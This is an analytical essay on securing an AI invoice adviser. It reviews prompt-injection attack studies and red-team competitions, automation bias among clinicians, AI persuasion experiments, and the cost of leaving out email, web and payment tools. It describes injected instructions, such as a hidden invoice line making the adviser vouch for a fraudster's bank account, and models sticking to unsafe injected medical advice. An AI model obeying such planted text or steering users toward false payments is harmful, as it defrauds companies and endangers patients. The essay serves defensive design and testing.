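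Defences that limit what the agent can do held up better under adapted attacks. Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks into three groups according to how much each request left open. Attack success against DRIFT and two similar defences, Progent and ROPE, stayed at or below 11% in every group. DRIFT reduced task completion on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points. *AutoDojo* shares four authors with ROPE, so an independent test of ROPE would be welcome. These tests are only indirect evidence about exclusions, because the defences restrict an agent's tool calls rather than permanently removing a whole class of tools.

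The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside material decide what to do, such as by asking the agent to complete everything on a to-do list. In each of the other groups, where the user at least named the action, it succeeded in 63.9% of cases or fewer. Clerks are likely to give the adviser requests as loose as "deal with this morning's invoices", so testers need to include such requests.

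### Adaptive testers

An adaptive tester knows which tools and connections the invoice adviser has, changes the attack after each failure, and counts any route out of the system as a success. If the email function has been removed, the tester looks for other routes the builder forgot, such as an image, a shared folder or a second agent.

Public competitions give the best picture of what many determined people can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for those typed directly to the model. With a selection of the attacks, ten tries brought the success rate close to 100% for most models.

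Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later competition with 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 13 models. Participants broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were still finding new successful attacks at much the same rate per attempt when the competition ended.

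The participants could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A fraudulent supplier would normally have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. In most of the scenarios, participants also had to keep the attack out of the agent's final answer, and 8,648 attempts met all the conditions. Testers need the record of tool calls and network traffic to catch attacks that the final answer doesn't show.

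Testers cannot rely on attacks collected on a weaker model to test a more robust one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen but failed against every closed model. A company that used only those 95 to test an adviser built on a closed model would probably see no failures and learn very little.

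An average success rate over many attacks can hide the ones that matter. CAISI tested five attacker goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agent carried them out 57% of the time on average. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and then demanding a ransom. One of the goals that often succeeded was running a malicious program, which could enable many further attacks. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each goal separately. For the invoice adviser, testers could report separate rates for leaked prices, false approvals and altered drafts.

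Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. When CAISI tried each of the five goals 25 times, the average rose from 57% to 80%. Testers should therefore try each poisoned invoice several times.

A small company cannot organise a competition with a $40,000 prize fund like Dziemian and colleagues' one. Automated tests are much cheaper. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running the full set of 629 attack cases on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024. A reasonable compromise would be to run automated tests after every change and pay skilled people to attack the system before launch and after any major redesign.

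### What zero failures prove

If testers make 240 attempts to get data out of the adviser and all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 240 fail is (1 − *p*)²⁴⁰. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 1.25% (0.9875²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.049), so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1.25%.

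Dividing 3 by the number of attempts, as for the assistant that withstood some 6,000 attacks, gives nearly the same answer.

| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% |
| 240 | About 1.25% |
| 600 | About 0.5% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

If the true rate were at the 1.25% limit, a supplier who sent one poisoned invoice a month would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in a year (1 − 0.9875¹²). A test of 240 attempts also couldn't rule out the 0.5% rate that participants achieved against Claude Opus 4.5, because at that rate all 240 attempts would fail about 30% of the time.

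The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. AgentDojo's Workspace environment has 240 attack cases, but they come from combining 40 tasks with six attacker goals, and a standard attack uses the same wording in all of them. If a filter recognises that wording, it may block all 240, and the testers will have learned little more than they would from a single attempt. They would learn more from 240 attacks that differ in wording, type of document and the route by which data could leave.

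Even then, the limit applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. PIGuard's score of zero against the standard attack was correct, but it did not predict the 28% that Ma and colleagues found with adapted attacks. Testers also have to restart the count when the company changes the adviser's model, because attacks that failed on the old model may work on the new one.

Inspecting the code gives better evidence that the adviser has no email tool than 240 failed attacks do. Attack tests are more useful for finding routes that nobody knew to inspect, and one successful attack is enough to show that a route exists. Once an engineer has closed the route, the testers can repeat the attack to confirm that it no longer works.

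## What harm can a system that only advises still do?

An invoice adviser with no email, web or payment tools can pass every test for leaks and still cost the company money, because a clerk acts on what it writes. For example, a hidden instruction in an invoice can make the adviser recommend paying.

Suppose an attacker sends an invoice in the name of a real supplier, with the attacker's bank account on it and a hidden line telling the adviser to describe the account as confirmed. The adviser correctly reports that the price matches the contract, but falsely reports that the supplier has confirmed its new bank details. The clerk copies the account number into the bank's website. The network logs show nothing unusual, because the adviser only read the invoice and wrote a report, as it normally does.

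The attacker may not need the hidden line. A forged letter saying that the supplier has changed banks contains a false statement but no instruction to the model, so training a model to ignore commands in documents does not help it notice that the statement is false. Fraudsters sent such letters to human clerks long before language models existed. The adviser can also give bad advice without an attacker, for instance by misreading a contract.

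In each case, money moves only if the adviser gives wrong advice and the clerk accepts it. Most experiments on these two steps come from medicine, where researchers can compare a recommendation with a known right answer.

### An injection study in medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025) examined harm that was entirely in a model's text. The study simulated conversations between a patient and a language model in 12 scenarios and tried to make the model recommend an unsafe or unsuitable treatment. In one scenario, the attack promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient with nausea. Others promoted an opioid for a headache or red ginseng for a patient with cancer.

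Each conversation had six turns. The researchers' software added the injection to the patient's message in the third turn, and the model made its main recommendation in the fourth. The patient asked about safety in the fifth turn and got follow-up advice in the sixth. Some injections used the patient's own details to make the treatment sound reasonable. Others supplied invented evidence, such as a fake guideline or meta-analysis (a study that pools other studies' results). Lee and colleagues ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the injection, for a total of 216 conversations.

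| Model | Unsafe advice in the fourth turn | Still giving it in the sixth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 100% | 86.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.3% | 38.9% |
| All three | 94.4% | 69.4% |

Without an injection, the models gave such advice in only 4 of 108 conversations. The last column matters because the clerk might ask the adviser whether it is sure about the new bank account. In most of these conversations, the model kept to its bad advice after the patient asked about safety, so asking the same model again is a poor check.

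Lee and colleagues then ran the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three leading models of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. Five runs are too few to give a precise rate. Recommending the drug in all five is compatible with a true rate as low as about 55% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The attack was also easier than an invoice fraudster's would be, because the injection was part of the patient's own message, as if malicious code in the browser had altered it on the way to the model. Models are supposed to do what their user asks, so the 94% success rate is weak evidence of how often a poisoned invoice would fool a good model in late 2026. The invented evidence is more worrying. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models cannot reliably tell genuine sources from well-formatted fakes, and an invoice adviser's main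 input is documents that outsiders have formatted. The experiment also had no doctor checking the advice, so it measured only the model's part in the harm.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation that people with other things to do give less attention to a machine that is usually right. A language model may make this worse because it writes fluently, though the review found no study that had tested this directly.

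Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

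Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all six cases, but only three contained errors, so if the whole loss came from those three, it was about 28 points on each. The doctors did not have to look at the advice, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in each group did.

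Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A clerk whose adviser has been right about several hundred invoices has seen many more correct suggestions than the ten used to establish trust in this experiment.

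Other studies found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below a threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but appeared to make the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations.

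The lung figure is so low partly because the model was seldom wrong. Its prediction was incorrect in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologist adopted the error in 12 of those, or about a tenth. For ordinary mistakes, the 0.6% is more useful because it accounts for how rarely they occur. But an attacker chooses which invoice the adviser gets wrong, so the company then depends on how the clerk responds to wrong advice. A good record on other invoices may make the clerk less watchful.

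People may also fail to learn from the results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI's wrong classifications together with evidence that contradicted them, and the physicians kept trusting the classifications. In one experiment, the physicians also failed to notice that the treatment had no effect on either group of patients.

### Whether shorter answers or visible reasoning help

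A builder can change how the adviser presents its recommendation. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an answer's length affects how well people catch errors in it. The 24 participants, mostly professionals used to analytical work, judged 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to critical-thinking questions. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact, so a careful reader could see the mismatch. The researchers sorted the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into thirds by length. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

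| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model was wrong | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) |
| The model was right | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) |

Even at the best length, people missed nearly half of the wrong answers. The advantage of medium length is less certain, because there were only seven wrong answers across three lengths, an average of two or three per length. The wrong medium-length answers may have contained more obvious errors. The study is a reason to avoid long recommendations by default, but not to aim for a particular word count.

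Showing the reasoning seems a more direct remedy. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested it on 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They used a kind of model built to be interpretable, which first detects a few features that a person can recognise and then calculates its answer from those features alone. One of their two studies resembles the clerk's problem, because participants had to decide whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model looked for six features, including time pressure and a request to reply. Each participant saw ten emails, eight of which the model had classified correctly.

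People working alone were right 76% of the time. Their accuracy was 81% when they saw the model's answer and 83% when they also saw the features, but the difference between these two was not significant. The features did help when the model was wrong, raising accuracy from 55% with the answer alone to 68%. Some participants could also correct a feature and watch the answer change, but this gave no further improvement with emails, and 36% of those who could do this never tried it.

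In the second study, people classified photographs of two species of sparrow, an unfamiliar task with features that were easier to see. Those who corrected the model's features at least once were 86% accurate, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. This may be because more motivated people chose to make corrections, although the same comparison showed no such gain with emails. Bogani and colleagues conclude that interpretable models help when people find the task hard, can easily recognise the features and interact with the model.

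These results do not carry over easily to an invoice adviser that runs on a language model. The features in Bogani and colleagues' system determine its answer, whereas a language model's explanation is more text, which may not match how the model reached its recommendation. An attacker who can influence the recommendation can also influence the explanation. Explanations also did little in a trial of biased medical AI by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73.0%. With visual explanations added, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different from the fall without them.

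### An experiment in which text moved money

The doctors in these trials were trying to get the right answer, and nobody had told the AI to persuade them. A hijacked adviser, however, might try to persuade its user to make a payment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), measured how well models persuade when researchers instruct them to.

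In the last of the four experiments, each of the 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 and some with one of 18 professional canvassers. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years, and they earned £140 an hour, with prizes for the most persuasive.

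On average, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI was more than three times as effective, even though it could not take the money itself. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. This would not matter to a fraudster, who needs the clerk to agree only once.

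The other experiments, on political opinions, suggest why the AI did so well. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the message length and speed of a human debater, it made about 12 and did no better than elite debaters who had practised against it. The claims did not have to be true, since participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

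The donation result is good evidence that text alone can get people to hand over money, but much weaker evidence about professional advice. The participants were giving a small bonus they had just received to a well-known charity, and had no duty to check anything. A clerk spends the company's money, can check the contract and may have to explain a false payment afterwards. But a clerk may also be less on guard, because people generally know that a fundraiser wants their money, while a clerk expects the adviser to be neutral. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their results may not hold for larger sums, or for persuaders whom people already know and trust. Nobody in the experiments tried to get a professional to approve a fraudulent payment, so how often that would succeed remains unknown.

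### Showing the sources

The clerk has a better chance of catching a false recommendation if the adviser shows which documents it relied on. But sources can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found this effect among 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions on their own. They then saw an AI's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

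Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's, and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Much depended on whether they thought a citation supported the AI:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
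| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The second row rests on only 48 decisions. The study shows that people can read a source, believe it supports a wrong answer and abandon a right one. It cannot establish that the citations caused the mistakes, because every physician saw citations and the comparison uses their own opinion of them.

If a letter about a supplier's change of bank is forged, the adviser would repeat the false claim with an accurate link to the letter. Sources therefore help the clerk most when they come from records that the sender of the invoice could not have written, such as the signed contract or the company's own list of supplier accounts. The adviser's screen could show who supplied each source. Ordinary software should add these labels, because an injected instruction could make the model mislabel its sources.

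### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can be another model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. This group's reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

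The trial tested both additions together, so the gain may not have come from the second opinions alone. The researchers had also planted the errors in ChatGPT's output, so the three other models could still give different answers. If three models read the same forged letter, all three may treat it as genuine, and the clerk would see a green light. A model that reviews the invoice adviser's work should therefore use different material, such as the contract, the delivery record and the account number on file, and should not be given the supplier's letter.

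Medical Economics reports research in which having a person double-check an AI made the results worse on tasks where the AI alone outperformed people. One reason is that people, especially experts, often override advice that is better than their own judgement. Those comparisons are of average accuracy, though, and a company worried about fraud may accept a few needless queries to suppliers to stop one large false payment.

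A human reviewer who sees the adviser's recommendation first is exposed to the same bias as the clerk. Having people decide before they see it is not enough. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had recorded their own answers first, yet they gave up 17 of their 48 correct ones when the AI was wrong. The second reviewer's decision should therefore be kept separate, so that the reviewer cannot quietly change it to match. If it differs from the first decision, the payment should be held until someone has looked into the disagreement.

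### Verifying payment details independently

To check whether a change of bank account is genuine, the clerk can phone the supplier on a number the company had before the letter arrived. None of the trials described here tested this check, so the case for it rests on how it works. The real supplier knows which bank it uses, so the clerk doesn't have to spot the forgery. All the other checks depend on somebody judging whether a document or a recommendation looks right. In Bogani and colleagues' email study, people without AI support misjudged about a quarter of the emails, although the researchers had picked difficult ones.

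Calling the supplier to check an invoice works only if the clerk gets the phone number from a source other than the adviser. The adviser may give the number printed on a forged letter, and whoever answers will confirm what the letter says. Replying to the email that the invoice came with carries the same risk.

Ordinary software can keep the clerk from skipping the call. It can compare the account number on each invoice with the one in the supplier records, and hold any payment where they differ until a second employee has recorded the call. The model isn't involved in this comparison, so no wording in an invoice can make two different numbers pass as a match. The model's read-only login keeps it from editing the supplier records, but staff must not update them from its summary alone.

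Verifying the account does not show whether a genuine supplier delivered the goods it billed for, or whether a hidden instruction made the adviser overlook a price increase. Catching these problems requires comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and software can do much of this when the records are in a fixed format. If a vaguely worded contract might allow an extra charge, the clerk has to read the clause, and the adviser helps most by finding the page.

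## How much usefulness is lost?

The company mainly loses staff time by leaving out email, webhooks and payments, because the clerk can still do by hand what the adviser recommends. Leaving out the web can also make the recommendation itself worse, because the adviser may lack a fact it needs. The loss depends on how many invoices the company handles and how often the adviser needs information that isn't in the company's records.

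### The cost of each missing tool

If the AI has no messaging tool, the clerk has to copy each draft into a mail program, find the right address and attach the documents. Suppose the company receives 300 invoices a month and queries one in ten. At two minutes an email, this takes an hour a month. The loss is much larger for tasks that are mostly messaging, such as reminding hundreds of customers about late payments.

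Without webhooks, the accounting system doesn't update automatically when the adviser finishes. The clerk has to open the system, find the invoice and enter the decision, and may mistype an amount or forget the entry. If the company keeps deliveries, invoices and payments in three separate programs, somebody has to copy the result from one to the next. An invoice that arrives on Friday evening has to wait for a clerk to handle it on Monday.

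When the adviser has no payment tool, suppliers wait longer for their money, and the delay can cost the company more than the clerk's labour. If a supplier offers 2% off a $5,000 invoice for payment within ten days, missing the deadline costs $100. That would cover the clerk's labour on 75 invoices, at two minutes each and $40 an hour. The company can avoid much of this loss by having the adviser put invoices with expiring discounts at the top of the clerk's list.

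Messaging, web and payment tools carry out a decision that somebody has already made. Web browsing can also supply the evidence for the decision, so an adviser usually loses the most usefulness without it. A model's built-in knowledge stops at the end of its training data, so the adviser may apply last year's tax rate or treat a supplier that has since gone bankrupt as sound. The clerk could look up the fact and load the page, but first has to notice that something is missing, and a recommendation based on an old tax rate looks much like one based on the current rate. Multi-step research, which ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode disables, suffers more because each page may determine what to look up next, and the clerk would have to fetch them all.

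### The same models with and without web search

Researchers can measure the loss of usefulness by giving a model the same questions with and without web search. Few studies from 2025 or 2026 have done so, and most of their tests are small or use small models.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested models on 783 questions about facts that predate their training cutoffs, such as who ran a particular foundation in 2016. The current version reports tests from August 2026. Each model could choose to search up to twice per question. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 41.4% correctly without search and 74.7% with it. Of the 681 questions on which it searched, 295 answers changed from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong.

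Kale's results for larger models are less reliable because the paper's tables contradict each other. One table gives GPT-5 an accuracy of 75.5% without search, but another implies that it answered at most 365 of the 783 questions correctly, or about 47%.

Kale also wrote 288 questions about facts that had changed since the models' training, such as who currently holds an office. With search available, the four models answered 61% to 71% correctly. Every answer that a model gave without searching was wrong, but this follows from how Kale chose the questions and does not show how often an ordinary business question would go wrong. The models skipped the search on 6% to 12% of these questions even though the wording asked about the present, so they did not always detect that their knowledge was out of date.

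*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest professional comparison. The Code sets out how ships must carry hazardous cargo, and a mistake can cause a fire or an explosion. The researchers tested three small models with little or no step-by-step reasoning. One set of questions covered details in the Code's list of more than 3,000 substances and articles, such as where on a ship a substance may be carried. The other set consisted of multiple-choice questions from professional training courses. Most of the team works for NCB Hazcheck, which sells such courses.

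Two smaller tests also found gains from search. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two small open-weight models a search tool for French trivia questions. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) asked leading models difficult questions about a collection of office documents, some from the 1930s.

| Test | Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kale, older facts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% |
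| Thomas and colleagues, looking up entries | GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2% | 81.9% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.9% | 87.8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 69.3% |
| Thomas and colleagues, multiple choice | GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 51.0% |
| *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* | Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 63% |
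| *OfficeQA Pro* | GPT-5.4 | Under 1% | 11.3% |

Search helped most when the answer was a specific published fact. It added 25 percentage points on average on the dangerous-goods lookups, but made almost no difference overall on the multiple-choice questions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with it. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice questions depend more on reasoning about the options than on finding a fact. Checking a supplier's registration number is closer to the lookups, while deciding whether a contract allows an extra charge is probably closer to the multiple-choice questions.

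Other professional tests found little or no benefit from search. *PanCanBench* (2026), which covers pancreatic cancer, found no significant improvement for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Search sometimes made an answer less complete. For example, one model left out an explanation of clinical trial phases that it had included without search. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used models on questions that real users had asked chatbots, and found that search did not consistently make the answers more reliable, fair or safe.

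In a small test, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) had four models make numerical estimates on subjects including health and personality, with 25 questions from each dataset. Search made the estimates worse overall, and Claude Sonnet's median error more than doubled. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in that setting, seemed to improve, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers think search disrupts models that already know the subject well and modestly helps those with gaps.

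Search can also make a model overconfident. Kale asked each model to state how confident it was in its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 14 to 26 percentage points when search was available. A clerk who relies on the adviser's stated confidence would find it less reliable with search, even though the answers are more accurate.

Using a stronger model or loading the right documents can recover part of the loss without giving the adviser web access. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 88% to 90% of the dangerous-goods lookups right without search, slightly more than any of the three small models got with search. In *OfficeQA Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored only 11.3% with web search alone, but 57% to 65% when the researchers also supplied the pages that held the answer. The model still had web search then, so the gain doesn't come from the documents alone, but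 they held most of what it had lacked.

For the invoice adviser, the files are the contracts, orders and delivery records that the company already holds. A shipping company could buy the official edition of the dangerous-goods rules and load it. Even with a stronger model and loaded documents, an adviser without web access would miss recent events, such as a supplier going bankrupt yesterday. None of these studies tested an adviser on real business decisions with the company's own records loaded, so the size of the loss in that setting is unknown.

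### A language model as a bank's cash manager

Payments are easier to separate from advice. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025) shows what the advice might look like. In it, Aldasoro and Desai, economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Canada, tested whether a language model could help a bank decide when to send large payments to other banks.

In the payment systems studied, each payment settles individually and immediately, so the sending bank needs the money ready. Setting money aside is expensive because the bank has to pledge assets for it. Setting aside too little delays payments, and the bank may run out before it has to send an urgent one. A cash manager has to balance the expense against the risk of delays without knowing exactly what will come in or go out.

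Aldasoro and Desai described three simple scenarios to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and asked what it would do. They gave it no special training and repeated each prompt ten times in fresh sessions.

| Scenario | Usual recommendation | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may follow. | Hold both payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. | Send $1 and hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
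| The bank must decide how much to set aside for a $5 payment and a probable urgent $10 payment, with two incoming payments of $5 very likely. | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

The model's answers were consistent but not necessarily right. In the first scenario, it held both payments in every run, even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%. The prompt gave no cost for delay, so nobody can tell whether this caution was justified. Aldasoro and Desai call the second recommendation "not fully optimal" because it neither kept all the available money nor made full use of the expected income.

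In the third scenario, $5 is a sensible amount, but the model's explanation understates the risk. It gives the chance of having to borrow as 0.045%, which assumes that both incoming payments must fail. One failure is enough to leave the bank $5 short if it has to make the urgent payment. With a 99% chance of receiving each incoming payment and a 90% chance of having to make the urgent one, the bank would have to borrow about 1.8% of the time (0.9 × (1 − 0.99²)), roughly 40 times the model's figure. A cash manager who used the explanation to check the recommendation would have approved a sensible amount based on a wrong estimate of the risk.

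The researchers also had ChatGPT's agent mode fill in an online form of multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. The agent completed the form on its own and tended to ask for human help when something looked suspicious, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million.

No real money moved in these tests, and no human cash managers answered the same questions. Each scenario covered a single bank, and the prompt supplied the probabilities, which a real cash manager has to estimate. Aldasoro and Desai suggest that banks could automate routine cash management while keeping a person involved. They warn, however, that staff may lose the skill to do it themselves and that many banks relying on similar systems could react the same way at once.

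The study shows that a model can produce this kind of advice without a payment tool, but it does not measure how much a bank would lose by withholding one. The tool would matter more if the advice went out of date within minutes, as it could when large payments arrive all day. Banks already use rule-based software for simple decisions about small, non-urgent payments, so a bank can withhold the tool from its language model without having to send every payment by hand.

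### When does leaving out the payment tool pay for itself?

All the inputs to this illustrative calculation are assumptions. A company larger than the one in the earlier examples pays 10,000 invoices a year. A payment tool would save two minutes on each, and the clerk's time costs $40 an hour.

- Time saved: 10,000 × 2 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours a year.
- Money saved: 333 hours × $40 ≈ $13,300 a year, or about $1.33 an invoice.

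Suppose each wrongful payment that the tool causes costs the company $200,000. The tool saves $1.33 per invoice, so it breaks even if it adds a risk of 1.33 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 150,000, per invoice. If the risk is higher, the company is better off without the tool. At 10,000 invoices a year, the break-even risk amounts to about one wrongful payment every 15 years.

| Added risk per invoice | Wrongful payments expected | Expected loss a year | Yearly gain or loss from the tool |
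|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | One a year | $200,000 | Loss of about $186,700 |
| 1 in 150,000 | One in 15 years | About $13,300 | About zero |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One in 100 years | $2,000 | Gain of about $11,300 |

The company can measure the time saved in an afternoon with a stopwatch. Even if the tool saved four minutes instead of two, the break-even risk would only double, to 1 in 75,000. The added risk is much harder to estimate. The company would need about 450,000 independent invoices without a wrongful payment to show with 95% confidence that the added risk is below 1 in 150,000, using the same rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. That would take 45 years at its normal volume, and the company would have changed models many times by then.

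Attack tests can help with part of the estimate. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 carries an attack and 0.2% of attacks succeed, the single-attempt rate that Schneier quotes for Claude Opus 5. Attacks then add a risk of 1 in 500,000 per invoice and an expected loss of $4,000 a year, so the tool saves money overall. If 2.9% of attacks succeed, roughly the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol, the expected loss rises to $58,000 and the tool costs far more than it saves. The two rates come from different tests, and either might be wrong for payment fraud. The share of invoices that carry attacks is a guess, and the model's ordinary mistakes would add to the risk in both cases.

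Only the added risk counts, because clerks also make wrongful payments. If the software made fewer than the clerk, the added risk would be negative, and the company would save on wrongful payments as well as on the clerk's time. If a wrongful payment cost $2,000 instead of $200,000, the break-even risk would be about 1 in 1,500, which is much easier to test. A company that could not survive losing $200,000 should demand a lower risk than this calculation suggests, because the calculation averages losses over 15 years and a single early loss could put the company out of business.

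### Would systems that act replace systems that advise?

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI and statistics, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people who build advisory systems will be under constant pressure to let them act. He expects companies that remove the person to outcompete those that do not, because a system that has to wait for a person is slower and more expensive than one that acts. He also argues that acting makes a system more capable, because a system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to keep calculating will learn more than one that has to work with whatever people give it.

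The search results above give the technical argument some support, because models that could look things up usually answered factual questions better. But looking things up does not require a payment tool. An adviser could get much of the benefit Branwen describes by gathering information, while a person keeps control of payments.

The economic argument holds whether or not acting is the better policy. Suppose the added risk from the payment tool is 1 in 50,000, three times the break-even level. A company that used the tool would lose money on average, but it would have about an 82% chance of going a year without a wrongful payment (0.99998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Until its first large loss, it would look more efficient than a cautious rival, whose managers would have trouble explaining why they still employed someone to make the payments.

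Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, argues for building capable systems that do not act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" trained to explain observations, whereas current training largely teaches models to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain each answer is. They aim to build a system with no goals of its own.

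Bengio mainly worries that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, which is a much larger danger than a false invoice. His proposal also goes further than leaving out tools. An invoice adviser built on an ordinary language model may have been rewarded in training for completing tasks, and it might behave like an agent as soon as somebody gave it tools. If the design works as intended, a Scientist AI would lack the goal of completing tasks, whatever tools it was given.

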